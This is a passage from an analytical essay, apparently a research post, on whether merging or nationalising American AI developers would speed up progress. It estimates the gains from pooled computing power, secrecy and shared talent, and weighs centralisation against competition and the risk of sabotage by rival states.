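Public ownership would be a more direct route to a single project. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Trump had named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take a share. Shares in three rivals would not merge them, although an owner of all three would gain little from a race between them. In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the market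 found them financially unviable. That would rescue failing companies, and might well give them less money than they spend now. Ackerman was still demanding nationalisation on 30 October, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Aschenbrenner's forecast has until 2028 to come true, but Washington is still far from fulfilling it.

### The bomb's conditions and a merged project's

The table compares the atomic bomb project with one that merged all the American AI developers in the late 2020s. The entries in the right-hand column are judgements, since nobody has designed such a merged project in detail.

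| Condition | Atomic bomb | Merged American AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Prior effort | About $15 million on fission research, 1939 to 1941 | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Rivals | Almost none with serious resources by 1943 | Several Chinese developers, four to six months behind on Epoch AI's index |
| Secrecy | Hidden from the public, but not from Soviet spies | Possible for new work, while much of the existing method is public |
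| Threshold | Critical mass | None so far, though full automation of AI research might act as one |
| Rise in spending | About 180-fold between 1941 and 1944 | A few-fold at most |

A government could reduce the number of competitors by merging AI companies, but the merged project would start with systems that several companies had already spent years improving, so the easy gains would be gone. The main exception is Byrnes's undiscovered learning algorithm, because little of today's money goes into looking for it. But a merger would not make anyone more likely to discover it, since a project under political pressure to beat China would probably fund methods that already worked, and fewer independent laboratories would be left to try anything else.

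Merging the American developers would also leave them with Chinese competitors. Aschenbrenner wanted to include Britain, Japan and South Korea, modeled on the secret agreement in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers a project run by several countries, which would leave even fewer rivals. Unless China joined, the result would resemble the race to build intercontinental missiles more than the race to build the bomb.

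Some people compare the cost of training AI to critical mass. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argued that huge computing clusters are a choke point, like uranium enrichment, which makes AI different from electricity or the internet. The comparison is useful for deciding what a government could monitor and control, but it does not show that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Half of a critical mass gave its owner no bomb, whereas a cluster half the size trains a somewhat weaker model that its owner can still sell.

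The largest difference is in spending. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's at 0.8%, or $244 billion. A state that matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would add only about a sixth to the $725 billion that the four big technology companies planned to spend in 2026. A 180-fold increase, like the one in fission spending, would bring that $725 billion to about $130 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

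Aschenbrenner cites Covid-19 as a precedent for a sudden mobilisation, when Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The same share would now be about $3 trillion. If the government spent all of it on AI in one year, on top of the four companies' plans, total spending would be about five times what the companies plan to spend, but much of the money would push up the price of chips before factories could make more of them.

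### How much pooling computing power would add

The clearest effect of a merger would be to put more computing power behind one system. Suppose that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and that merging the developers multiplies what the leader can use by *k*. The merged project is then ahead of the old trend by

ln *k* ÷ ln 5 years

Merging four equal developers (*k* = 4) gains 0.86 years. At the fourfold annual growth rate that Berg and Ho use, the same merger gains exactly one year.

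| Change | Increase in computing power | Years gained at 5 times a year | Years gained at 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two equal developers | 2 times | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Merge four | 4 times | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Merge eight | 8 times | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Merge four and devote five times the share to one training run | 20 times | 1.9 | 2.2 |

At fivefold annual growth, a ten-year jump would need nearly 10 million times as much computing power. At fourfold growth, it would need about a million times as much. No merger could come close to either figure, because the world does not have a million developers of that size.

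Real developers have unequal amounts of computing power, which makes the gain from a merger smaller. If four of them hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total, merging them multiplies the largest one's supply by only 2.5, and the gain falls to about seven months. In general, this multiplier, *k*, is one divided by the largest developer's share, so a merger adds less in a field that is already concentrated.

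The gain also happens only once. After the merger, the project's computing power would grow at the same rate as before unless somebody paid for more. Researchers would have to move, agree on one design and adapt their software to different chips, and any time lost doing so would reduce the gain. If this stopped progress for six months, a lead of 0.86 years over the old trend would shrink to about four months.

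Berg and Ho reached similar figures from detailed estimates of chips and power. Consolidation alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, which they thought would bring progress forward by about a year. They then estimated the largest training run possible for a national project with consolidated resources and spending on the scale of Apollo. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough chips for a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A second estimate, based on projected sales by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was about 3 × 10²⁹, assuming that the project got most of the chips in the United States.

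They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations for a training run by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run at the time and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4. This would put the project roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The two estimates agree mainly because American companies were already on course to buy about that many chips. Most of the two-year lead would therefore come from using the chips for one purpose rather than from new money.

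Berg and Ho pointed out that this may be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, might prompt a government to start such a project but would also make the chips hard to get. Very large training runs also need smaller trial runs first, and these take time whatever the budget. Private spending has since passed the level they assumed for the state. Even if their estimate is right, the full project would get only a fifth of the way to a ten-year jump.

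### Ideas, talent and automated research

The pooling calculation covers only computing power, but a merger would also combine the developers' secrets. Suppose each of four developers has made discoveries worth three months of progress that the other three don't know about. If none of the discoveries overlap, each developer gains nine months from sharing. Together with the gain from pooled computing power, that would put the merged project a little over a year and a half ahead of trend. This estimate is generous, because rivals often make the same discoveries, as Dasgupta and Maskin's model suggests, and staff who change jobs already carry many secrets between companies.

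But computing power is only one source of progress in AI. If better algorithms account for half of that progress, four times as much computing power is equivalent to about five months of overall progress rather than ten.

The benefit of pooling talent is harder to quantify. A single project could keep four teams from running the same experiment and put the best specialists from every company on the same problem. It would also have one set of managers deciding which ideas to try. DeepMind's success with AlphaFold 2 shows that a large, well-organised team can outperform many small ones. The leading AI developers already have such teams, so merging them would gain much less.

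The remaining possibility is that the project automates AI research. A merger would bring that forward by perhaps one or two years. It would not determine whether progress then accelerates, because Eth and Davidson's *r* would be the same for one project as for eight. But it would change the project's lead over its nearest rival when the acceleration began. A merger could therefore produce a decisive strategic advantage without a jump, since the merged American developers would have far more than the 30% of important research that Kokotajlo thought would probably be enough.

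### Models that stay inside

A project can also look abrupt because nobody outside saw the steps. The Manhattan Project hid its work from the public, including the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942. But even if the physicists had published everything, the first explosion would have been just as far ahead of the trend in explosives, because no weaker atomic bomb came before it. Secrecy could matter more for AI, where every version so far has been useful and a project could hide the intermediate ones.

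Suppose a developer's best system is *L* years ahead of the best public model, and the developer then stops releasing anything for *T* years while its own progress runs at *s* times the public rate. When it finally releases its best system, the public record is ahead of its old trend by

*L* + (*s* − 1) × *T* years

The table assumes a starting lead of half a year.

| Speed of hidden progress | Time hidden | Apparent jump |
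|---|---|---|
| Same as public rate | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| 1.9 times | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 times | 3 years | 3.2 years |
| 4.2 times | 3 years | About 10 years |
| 10.5 times | 1 year | 10 years |

A project that hides ordinary progress produces almost no jump, however long it keeps the work secret, because AI Impacts' measure accounts for the years that passed. The hidden work also has to be faster than work elsewhere. At METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speedup for Anthropic, a year of secrecy would produce a jump of well under two years. A national project that kept its work secret for three years, about as long as the Manhattan Project did, could produce a ten-year jump if its research ran a little over four times as fast as everyone else's.

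Developers kept several models partly or wholly out of public use in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic's early Claude Mythos Preview. These restrictions are much weaker than wartime secrecy, because OpenAI said publicly what its model could do and METR tested Anthropic's. Restricting a model can delay its economic effects without hiding roughly how capable AI has become.

A company that hides its best work for long loses revenue and perhaps its lead, but a state project would not need the revenue. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) identifies reduced access to advanced AI as one of the main effects of centralisation, because competition pushes developers to sell better products sooner and to more people. A merger could therefore make progress look more abrupt to the public than it was, by removing the incentive to release weaker versions,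 which Christiano's argument relies on.

### One project or several

Forethought does not treat centralisation as inevitable. Larger training runs push towards fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs. Competition law also works against a monopoly, and a government can work closely with several companies through contracts and partnerships, as the Commission proposed.

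A single project would not necessarily be faster. Pooled computing power would speed it up, but bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, and the American lead could then stay the same or shrink. China might also try to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan.

The case for a merger rests on safety as well as speed. A project with a long lead could pause for safety work at the most dangerous stage, which eight companies racing each other would find hard, as Aschenbrenner also argues. But Forethought notes that even with a longer lead, a government might find it politically harder to pause if it had justified the project by the need to beat China. Rivalry can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and some customers prefer a safer product.

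Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors able to spot misconduct and would be closer to the government, so a small group could more easily use it to seize control. Aschenbrenner sees the same danger in private control of AI, and trusts the courts, the constitution and the military chain of command more than a company's board. His argument is strongest if the alternative is one dominant company, and weaker if it is several companies that watch one another under regulation.

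Rules could limit the leading project's advantage without a merger. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, where "effective" also counts gains from better algorithms. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, rivals could never be more than about a year behind. This would make a decisive lead less likely and keep slightly worse models in other people's hands.

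### Sabotage by rivals

The Manhattan Project was at little risk of enemy attack, because Germany and Japan could not reach Tennessee with bombers and knew little about what was there. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a similar AI project would be much more vulnerable, because a state that saw a rival close to overwhelming superiority would have strong reason to stop it. That state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go on to attack power supplies or, as a last resort, data centres. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought it already existed. On this view, a national project to win the race would provoke attacks that prevented it from winning.

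The threat is more serious for a single large project than for several companies. Berg and Ho calculated that their largest training run would need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Nobody could hide such a site from satellites, and destroying it would set back the whole programme. However, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and argues that the laboratories' exposure to spying and sabotage is a reason for the government to step in. Forethought thinks a single project would probably be harder to steal from but would attract earlier and more determined attacks.

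Sabotage would stop a jump only if rivals knew when to act. They could see a giant data centre, but not whether the researchers inside had just found a better algorithm. An attack on a training run might delay the project by weeks rather than years if it kept copies of its work elsewhere. Spreading the training over several sites would make the project harder to hit, and Berg and Ho examined a single site only because it was the hardest case for the power supply. A nuclear-armed state might also hesitate to bomb another's data centres based on a guess about its software. The threat is most credible against a slow, visible project in which a government spends years building the largest cluster in the world, and least credible against a small team with an unexpected idea, as in Byrnes's scenario.
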